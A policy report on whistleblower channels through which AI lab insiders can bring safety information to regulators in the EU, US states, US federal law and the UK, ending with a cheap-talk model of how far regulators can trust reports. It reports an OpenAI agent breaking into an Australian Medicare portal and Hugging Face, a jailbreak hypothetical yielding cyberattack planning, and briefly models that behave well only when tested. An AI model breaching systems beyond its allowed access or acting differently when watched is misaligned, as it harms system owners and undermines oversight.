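# Channels for insiders to disclose private safety information to AI regulators

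## What do AI developers' staff know that regulators do not?

A disclosure channel is the whole route by which insiders can bring what they know about an AI developer to a regulator. It includes the rules on who may report what, to whom and under what protection, and what the regulator does with a report. An insider here is anyone who learns of a developer's conduct or systems through work, including current and former employees, contractors, and outside evaluators who test a model for the company. A regulator is any public body that can investigate or sanction a developer, such as a state attorney general or the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under European law.

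A typical case is the hypothetical in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), in which evaluators at a company find that its new model, after some jailbreaking (prompting that gets a model past its safeguards), will plan and carry out cyberattacks capable of crippling critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold constructed the case to show how uncertain the law is, and they doubted that the company had clearly broken any law. If the company also filed a safety summary with a regulator and left out the cyberattack result, an evaluator who read the summary would notice the omission at once, but an official would think it was complete.

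### What insiders can know

The evaluator's knowledge is private information, meaning that the insider has it and the regulator does not. At AI developers it comes in several sorts:

- Evaluation results, and how the company got them. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had sped through tests of the GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date, a report that the US senator Grassley (2024) took up in a letter to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. On paper a hurried test can look much like a thorough one.
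- Security lapses, above all in guarding model weights, the numerical parameters that anyone who copies them can use to run the model. For several protective practices, among them the detection of insider threats, outsiders cannot tell whether the leading developers follow them, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.
- Internal use of models that the company has not released. Severe dangers could arise at this stage, long before the public sees a product, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in late 2025.
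- Departures from published safety commitments, such as a release that skips a step in the company's own policy.
- Incidents that the company has not yet reported to anyone.

Audits and mandatory reports give regulators some of this information. But the developer writes the mandatory report and can comply by answering only the questions on the form. Auditors work with the access that the developer grants. Bommasani and colleagues say that before relying on an outside evaluation, a reader would have to know how long the evaluators had, how deep their access went, whether the developer paid them, and whether it limited what they could reveal. They also cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they tell the public. The average was 47% for information on risks and 31% for information on measures against them. Those scores are two years old and concern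 public rather than regulatory disclosure, so they indicate only how much developers withhold when disclosure is voluntary.

Regulators would probably still need insiders even if audits improved. Bullock and Arnold point out that securities trading has mandatory filings and an experienced regulator, yet the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The comparison is limited because financial fraud leaves accounts that an investigator can reconstruct, whereas worrying behaviour by a model may leave very little evidence. Insiders also lack some information. An engineer may see an alarming result, for example, and never hear that the problem was fixed a month later.

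### Breaches, lawful dangers and judgements

An insider may report a breach of law, a danger that breaks no law, or a judgement about an uncertain risk. Existing channels treat these very differently.

A breach of law is the easiest for a regulator to handle. If a statute requires a developer to report serious incidents and the developer hides one, the regulator can judge the conduct against that rule and can usually demand the records. Most whistleblower protection developed around cases like this.

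A danger that breaks no law is harder to classify. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. The risk and the breach of policy may both be clear, even though no statute forbids the release. Once a legislature requires developers to follow their published policies, the same conduct becomes illegal. Insiders have tried to get around the gap through securities law. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) describe the argument in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*: a company that fails to keep its public safety promises has misled its investors, and its staff may report that as fraud. They note that this does not help staff at a company that made no such promises.

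Staff also form judgements about uncertain risks. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, defined the "risk-related concern" he wanted staff to be free to raise as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future (Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*). This definition covers claims that no document can settle, such as a researcher's belief that a safeguard will fail within weeks of release, or that a model behaves well in tests only because it can detect that it is being tested. A log can prove that someone ran a test and got a certain score, but anyone reading it must still infer what the score means for people outside the company.

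Many of AI staff's worries are matters of judgment, because the harms they fear most have not happened yet and the methods for predicting them are new. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science and that experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are. Government has few people who could assess these judgments independently, which Wilson and colleagues count among the causes of the information gap. Honest colleagues can also interpret the same result in opposite ways. If a second engineer contradicts the first, the regulator learns that the question is open but almost nothing about whether the first engineer was sincere.

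Legislators have been wary of judgements for a related reason. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Bullock and Arnold expect that it would not cover fears of highly speculative future harms. They accept this limit because it helps prevent disgruntled employees from disclosing trade secrets under the pretext of a warning. The tradeoff may be sensible, but it gives the weakest protection to the concern most characteristic of AI staff.

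### What each side wants, and the forms a report can take

The insider usually wants the danger dealt with, but also wants to keep their job, unvested shares and reputation in a small field. Some insiders will have a quarrel with a manager or a stake in a rival research programme, and some will sincerely hold views about AI risk that most of their colleagues think extreme. The regulator cannot observe any of this directly. It wants to act on real problems without assigning its few investigators to non-meritorious reports, meaning reports of nonexistent problems, whether made in error or out of self-interest.

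Developers want to ship products, protect trade secrets and avoid liability. They also have some reason to welcome internal reports, because a manager who hears of a fault early can fix it cheaply, as Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI), told the publication Transformer. Koch, whose group campaigns for internal reporting systems, also said that an AI company he did not name had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

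An insider can disclose a concern internally to someone within the company, to a public authority (regulatory disclosure), or publicly to the press or anyone else outside. Most appear to start internally. The reporter who wrote the Transformer article said that almost all the whistleblowers he had worked with approached the media only after trying an official channel and failing. But people whose companies listened would have had no reason to call him, so we can't infer from his experience how often internal channels work.

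A report is anonymous if the regulator does not know who made it, and confidential if the regulator knows but keeps the name secret. People often use the two words as if they meant the same thing. In 2024, for example, lawyers wrote to the SEC about OpenAI on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. An investigator can call a confidential source with a follow-up question, but can reach an anonymous one only if somebody has set up a way to do so.

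Reports also differ in how much reason they give a regulator to believe them. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that can be sent without expense or risk, bind nobody, and cannot be checked by the receiver when they arrive. An unsigned web form reading "the safety team thinks this model is dangerous" is close to cheap talk. Verifiable disclosure is a message with evidence that the receiver can check, such as an internal document or a log. Many real reports fall between the two. Someone who signs a complaint and risks dismissal has something to lose by sending it, and someone who names the date and file of a missing test gives an investigator with legal powers a way to check the claim later.

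### How the subject arose

Public argument about these channels began with OpenAI's exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster on the company's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign one. In May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth; news outlets put it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. On 17 May Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms. According to her summary, quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity. OpenAI apologised, said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. By AIWI's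 account the company appears to have used such terms since 2017, which would mean that only insiders knew about the restriction for about seven years.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI (eleven) and Google DeepMind (two), six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI developers hold substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and safeguards and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They asked companies for four commitments: no agreements against risk-related criticism; a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body; a culture of open criticism; and no retaliation against staff who go public after other processes have failed. They conceded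 that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first.

In a complaint to the SEC in July, the whistleblowers' lawyer alleged that OpenAI's agreements prohibited staff from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them waive any right to a reward, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). Wilson and colleagues add the allegation that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI maintained that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, and in October it published its policy on raising concerns. The SEC has announced no action, and the allegations remain unproven.

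California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of academics what should replace it. In their June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues described the choices legislators face in writing a whistleblower law: whether to cover contractors and other third parties as well as employees, which topics to protect, and what procedure whistleblowers must follow. They suggested that legislators consider protecting reports about more than violations of law, perhaps by covering reports made in good faith, as some cybersecurity rules do. They were more cautious about covering more people, because that may require developers to build more reporting channels. They chose not to address enforcement or how whistleblower protections interact with non-disclosure agreements, although those agreements had started the controversy. Newsom signed SB 53, which has whistleblower provisions,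 three months after the report.

### Eighty-three days in 2026

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser) was researching a question about medical spending when it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. The model was experimental, meant for internal use, and didn't have the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It ran commands on the server and retrieved internal files, but OpenAI has found no sign that it opened anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

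OpenAI did not notice the breach for weeks. After the company's agents broke into the US firm Hugging Face in July, staff searched old training runs and found it. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that the security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 29 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the impact low. Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office heard of the breach on 19 September.

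By OpenAI's account, the company did not know about the incident for the first 54 days, so an insider channel could not have helped then. It might have shortened the next 29 days, when people at OpenAI knew and the government did not. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Such a duty would help, but when a company does not report an incident, its staff are the people most likely to know that the reporting period has begun.

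The notice also did not settle what had happened. OpenAI's email said that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but IT-Online's account of the company's later statement includes credentials among the things the agent retrieved. The later version may simply reflect further review. For those first days, the agency had little beyond OpenAI's description and its own server logs, which had not alerted anyone in June.

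### Two problems for any channel

The first task is to get insiders to speak, which fear of retaliation and ignorance both make difficult. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal, and courts find that kind of harm hardest to detect. These are single quotations and don't show how common such beliefs are.

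The regulator needs a reason to believe an insider's report. The report comes from a stranger and concerns a system the regulator cannot inspect, and the developer, which has better lawyers and more engineers, will probably deny it. Measures that protect the insider can conflict with those that make the report credible. Anonymity makes reporting safer but removes most of the usual grounds for trusting the report. An internal document is far more convincing than an unsupported claim, but if only four people had access to it, the developer can narrow its search for the source to those four.

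## Which channels to regulators exist today, and whom do they protect?

The EU AI Office was the first regulator to open an inbox designed for people who work on AI models. But most staff working on the leading models are in California, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI. EU law generally does not protect them there. California law protects many of them but does not provide a comparable inbox. Insiders face similar mismatches almost everywhere, because authorities will often read a report even when the law does not protect the person who sent it.

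### The EU AI Office

The AI Office launched its reporting tool on 24 November 2025. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page says senders can stay anonymous and still follow their report's progress and answer questions through an encrypted inbox.

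According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three staff members receive all reports sent through the office's whistleblowing channel, and they need the sender's consent before giving identifying information to a third party. The office has committed to confirm receipt within seven days and send feedback within three months, or six in some cases. AIWI advised the office on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral judge of them. It also acknowledged that it could not verify the protections in practice.

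The office also takes complaints through two other forms, so an insider could easily pick the wrong one. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that neither is anonymous. The general complaint form requires identification and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. The other form is for companies that build products on someone else's model, and they have to sign it. An engineer who knows that a developer skipped a risk evaluation should use the whistleblower tool.

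The law gave these people little protection during the tool's first eight months. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that nothing protected them from retaliation if they broke a confidentiality agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. The Commission added that Directive 2019/1937, the EU's general whistleblower law, would cover such reports from 2 August 2026.

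The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect six days before that date. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists its main changes as later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and simplifications. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments do not change the start date for whistleblower protection. The Commission also kept to 2 August for enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported, and whistleblower protection very probably began that day too.

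To qualify, an insider needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that it may show a breach of law. If the employer then dismisses or demotes them, the employer must show that the report was not the reason, according to *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*, an article published in Germany in June 2026. The same article warns that the directive does not excuse hacking into a system to obtain evidence. Each country applies the directive through its own laws, so the details vary. According to AIWI, the protection covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law.

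The office invites some reports that the directive does not protect. It welcomes reports about activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they break the AI Act, but someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may be protected only by the office's confidentiality. This gap matters less in Europe than in the United States because the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, so a company that ignores such a risk is often breaking the law.

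Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, have made a broader promise. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, quotes their commitment not to retaliate against "any person" who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks, if that person learned it through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The wording does not limit this to Europeans, employees or breaches of law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, while Meta has not. But the companies made the commitment to a regulator, and a dismissed engineer in San Francisco might have no way to enforce it in court.

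The AI Office can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission does not say on the tool's page how many reports have arrived or what became of them, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether insiders trust the tool.

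### California

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of computing. Its whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning staff in California who are responsible for assessing or managing risk. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

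The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the law for also requiring the harm to come about in one of several listed ways. The list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes that a system commits by itself, and a system's escape from its developer's control.

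Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Employees need only a good-faith belief to report through it, and the company must send them monthly updates on its investigation and response. To report outside the company, staff can use the Attorney General's general whistleblower hotline. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports each year from January 2027, which should give the first official evidence of how much they use the law.

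An older provision, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects every employee in California who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency or to a suitable person at the company. SB 53 made this protection more useful to AI staff because it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and bars them from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee in any department can therefore report a skipped step in the framework as a breach of law.

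An example shows the remaining gaps. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can carry out cyberattacks on the power grid. Three people know this: an evaluator on the company's risk team, an engineer who maintains its servers, and a researcher at an outside testing organisation. The company follows its framework fully, makes no false statement and releases the model.

- The evaluator can report the danger to the Attorney General under SB 53.
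- The engineer is not a covered employee and has no violation to report, so neither law protects them. If the company had lied about the test, section 1102.5 would apply.
- The researcher does not work for the developer. On a plain reading, neither law stops the developer from ending the researcher's access to its models.

SB 53 does not protect even the evaluator if the danger is of a kind the law doesn't list. While the law was still a bill, LawAI raised the case of a model that gives very effective help with conventional explosives and terrorist attacks. The enacted list also omits conventional explosives, so a report about such a model would be protected only if it involved a violation of law.

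The laws also differ in who may receive a report. Developers send their incident reports and their summaries of risk from internal model use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 directs covered employees to the Attorney General. If an evaluator reports that a summary omits a bad result, the Attorney General may not have that summary. The two offices would need to share files, and Ganz and Koch argue that both need access to technical AI expertise.

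A California evaluator who reports to the EU AI Office has even weaker protection. SB 53 does not list the AI Office among the recipients of protected disclosures, and section 1102.5 covers violations of American law. The evaluator would rely mainly on anonymity and the Code of Practice.

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its framework, fails to report an incident or makes a false statement. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, that is 0.02% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. A report that leads to such a fine may still matter to a company worried about bad publicity.

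Retaliation is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under California's SB 497, courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, and the employer must then rebut the presumption. But this helps only if the report concerned a suspected violation of law, as section 1102.5 requires for protection.

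### New York and Illinois

On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged people who knew of dangerous or possibly unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to her office (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). She directed them to its secure whistleblower portal. Anyone with relevant inside knowledge can use the portal, and the office accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). James did not name any company or investigation.

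New York Attorney General Letitia James's office can already act on some of the disclosures it receives. Lawyers writing for Mondaq in September pointed to the state's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and to the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. The RAISE Act, which James's office helped to draft, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety measures and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days SB 53 usually allows. On 17 November, James announced a specialist unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and advise on other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). New York may therefore soon have technical staff to review disclosures.

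The appeal created no new protection. Insiders in New York depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers employees, former employees and individual contractors. It protects reports of a suspected violation of law or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so the server engineer in the California example would probably have been better off in New York. Before going to a public body, however, the insider must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. The exceptions include imminent and serious danger and a reasonable belief that a supervisor would destroy evidence. An insider who sends an anonymous tip without first telling the employer may therefore be unprotected if someone identifies them.

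Illinois also has a law on frontier AI safety. The state's general whistleblower statute is broader than SB 53 in one respect. It protects any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths and no limit on how the harm might arise.

### US federal law

No federal statute specifically protects AI staff. The nearest substitute is securities law. The SEC accepts tips about possible securities violations from anyone, and tipsters can remain anonymous, although they must then act through a lawyer if they want a reward. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede people from contacting it, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC penalised Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over separation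 agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards.

The retaliation rules give less protection to people at private companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, even if they report it only to a supervisor. Congress later extended this protection to employees of public companies' subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court extended it to employees of their contractors. Staff at any other developer generally have to report to the SEC itself to gain federal protection. Their report must also concern a securities violation, so a danger that the company disclosed honestly would not qualify.

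The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House) would fill much of this gap. According to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a security vulnerability, an AI-related breach of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a supervisor. Anyone who suffered retaliation would have to show only that the report contributed to it, and could then win reinstatement, double back pay and damages. The bill offers no rewards for reporting.

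Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want it amended. The wording that worries them most is the phrase on responding appropriately, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. They add that the bill leaves out breaches of state law, although states have passed most of the relevant rules. It also would not cover many researchers at outside evaluation organisations, who may be the first to notice that a company has reported its test results selectively.

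In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January after the 3 November election (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

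Congress could also reduce existing protection. A legislative package by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would, for three years, displace state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said the package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Section 1102.5 might survive because it is a general employment law. But it protects reports of violations, and without SB 53 AI developers would have fewer legal duties whose violation an insider could report.

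The federal government also has no AI regulator that could investigate an insider's technical report. In 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's job is to test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and it has no power to punish them.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no whistleblowing statute specific to AI, but the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. They must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. When reporting to a regulator, they must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that regulator's remit. The remit requirement is difficult for AI staff because the UK has no single AI regulator. The Information Commissioner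 can take a report about personal data and the Health and Safety Executive one about safety at work, but a worker who fears that a model could help someone build a weapon has no obvious regulator to report to. The Act also voids any agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure.

### Trade secrets, confidentiality agreements and intermediaries

Almost any useful report from an insider at an AI developer contains information the company considers confidential. In the United States, two bodies of law govern whether the insider may disclose it.

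Under trade secret law, companies can sue people who disclose valuable secrets, and prosecutors can charge them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity suits a report to the SEC, or a report to California's Attorney General about a breach of SB 53, but it fits the other channels poorly. An official in Brussels is not a federal, state or local official. A California evaluator who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law is protected from retaliation by SB 53, but does not clearly have federal immunity for disclosing the trade secrets in the test report.

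The other is contract law. American courts usually enforce confidentiality agreements. They sometimes make exceptions for whistleblowers, but an employee cannot count on one in advance. Statutes can remove part of this uncertainty. SB 53 forbids a developer to make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, and the federal bill would stop employers from using contracts to waive its protections. In the EU, the directive lifts liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if the reporter had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. These exceptions cover only the protected report, so someone who attaches unrelated source code may still be liable for disclosing it.

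Few engineers could work this out alone, so intermediaries have appeared. AIWI's Contact Hub connects insiders with lawyers, many of whom work for free, and the group also offers grants towards legal defence. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts whether a concern has any technical basis, without revealing confidential information. Psst, another nonprofit, gives tech workers an encrypted digital safe where they can leave information, and helps connect people who have similar concerns. None of these groups can investigate a developer, and the law does not treat disclosures to them all alike. The trade secret immunity covers disclosures to a lawyer but not to an independent expert, which is a good reason for Third Opinion to keep confidential details out of its consultations.

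### How broad should protection be?

Campaigners want the law to protect more people and cover more kinds of reports. Sayidali and colleagues cite the signatories of the 2024 open letter, who were worried about risks that were not yet illegal. Gitau and colleagues point to financial regulation, where narrow readings of Sarbanes-Oxley led the Labor Department to dismiss more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law.

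The most serious objection to protecting disclosures is the risk of leaks. LawAI argues that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. These risks are much greater for publication than for a confidential report to a secure government office, and LawAI suggests that an official channel could partly meet companies' concerns, especially if it were the only protected route. Campaigners disagree about whether to protect publication. In July 2026 Ganz and Koch advised against protecting public disclosures in American law, because doing so would be unprecedented. In a paper they co-wrote with Gitau and others that same month, they asked Congress to protect public disclosure where official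 routes have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

Vague standards such as "substantial and specific danger" leave companies unsure what they must tolerate and staff unsure what they may report. SB 53 uses a more specific threshold of 50 casualties, but an evaluator cannot reliably estimate casualties from an ambiguous test result. Courts have at least interpreted the broader phrase, and federal employees have worked under it for more than three decades.

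Broader coverage would also take up companies' time and money. The lawyers writing for Mondaq expect New York's appeal to bring complaints "whether well-founded or not", and advise companies to consider internal investigations and, where they anticipate litigation, to preserve documents. Companies would bear much of this burden even if the law protected only reports of violations, because mistaken reports need investigating too. Protecting reports of lawful dangers would add cases in which a company that has broken no rule still has to defend its judgement to officials.

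The case for protecting outside evaluators and staff beyond the risk team looks strong. They often see the same evidence as the people SB 53 already protects, and the law could limit their disclosures to the same confidential recipients. It is less clear whether the law should protect reports of every serious danger, because that depends on how well officials can tell sound warnings from mistaken ones.

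| Channel and recipient | Who has protection | What they can report with protection | Belief required | Anonymous contact | Protection and start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office tool | Employees, contractors and others with work-related links, if EU law governs their contract | Breaches of the AI Act | Reasonable grounds to believe the report true | Yes, through a two-way inbox | Ban on retaliation, with the burden of proof on the employer; very probably from 2 August 2026 |
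| California SB 53: Attorney General, federal authorities, company | Employees in California responsible for risk | Catastrophic risks on the statutory list; breaches of SB 53 | Reasonable cause; good faith for the internal channel | Required inside large developers; general hotline at the Attorney General | Ban on retaliation and on contracts that prevent reports; January 2026 |
| California Labor Code 1102.5: government agencies, company | All employees in California | Violations of state, federal or local law | Reasonable cause | Depends on the agency | Ban on retaliation, presumed within 90 days; predates SB 53 |
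| New York Attorney General's portal | Employees, former employees and individual contractors, under Labor Law 740 | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Reasonable belief, usually after an effort to notify the employer | Accepts anonymous complaints | Ban on retaliation; already in force, with RAISE Act duties from January 2027 |
| SEC | Employees who report to the SEC; staff of public companies also for internal reports | Securities violations | Reasonable belief | Yes, through a lawyer if seeking a reward | Ban on retaliation and on impeding reports; in force |
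| AI Whistleblower Protection Act: regulators, Attorney General, Congress, company | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law; security vulnerabilities; substantial dangers without an appropriate response | Reasonable belief | Creates no inbox | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages; not yet law |
| UK regulators on the official list | Workers | Breaches of legal obligations; dangers to health or safety | Reasonable belief that the information is substantially true and within the regulator's remit | Depends on the regulator | Ban on dismissal and other harm; since 1999 |

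## When can a regulator believe a message that costs nothing to send?

An official may be right to act on an unsigned tip that can't be checked, depending mostly on what the sender wants the regulator to do. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" and have worked out how much information they can convey when the two sides' aims differ by a given amount.

### Safe or dangerous

Suppose a developer's new model is either safe or dangerous, and an employee knows which. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and has to decide whether to investigate. Investigating a dangerous model is worth 3 to the regulator, investigating a safe one is worth -1 because it wastes staff time, and doing nothing is worth 0. The regulator should therefore investigate if it thinks the chance of danger is above 25%, so at 10% it does nothing.

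If the employee, like the regulator, wants an investigation only when the model is dangerous, the regulator can act on the employee's message alone. The employee has no reason to lie, because calling a safe model dangerous would trigger an investigation the employee does not want. Truthful reporting by the employee and action on those reports by the regulator form an equilibrium, which means that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The equilibrium is informative because the message varies with the truth and the regulator rationally acts on it.

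Now suppose the employee wants an investigation whether or not the model is dangerous, perhaps because of a quarrel with a manager or a belief that nobody should release such models at all. This employee will always say "dangerous". A regulator that knows this learns nothing from the message. It still puts the chance of danger at 10%, so it does nothing, even when the employee is telling the truth.

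Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, make the same point with a job applicant who knows her own ability. The firm can just ask her how able she is if she would be unhappy in a job that did not suit her, but it learns nothing from her answer if she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability. A claim is credible when the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true.

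Regulators will rarely know which kind of employee has written to them, but they can estimate how far to trust a report with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose 80% of employees want an investigation only if there is danger, 20% want one regardless, and 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. All 100 dangerous models lead to a report, and so do 180 of the 900 safe ones. So 100 of the 280 reports, or 36%, concern a real danger. This percentage is the informativeness of a report, the probability that there is a real problem given that someone reported one.

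When 36% of reports are right, the regulator should investigate, although it will find nothing in almost two cases out of three. If half of the employees wanted an investigation regardless, only 18% of reports would be right, and the regulator would do better to ignore them all. The threshold is one third of employees. Above it, exaggeration by some employees leads the regulator to ignore the honest ones too.

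### When danger comes in degrees

Most dangers vary in severity, and a regulator can adjust the strength of its response. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much information a sender can convey in such cases. In the standard version of the model, the severity of the danger, t, lies between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic), and the regulator initially considers every value equally likely. The employee observes t and sends a message, and the regulator then chooses an action, a, between 0 (ignoring the matter) and 1 (halting the release).

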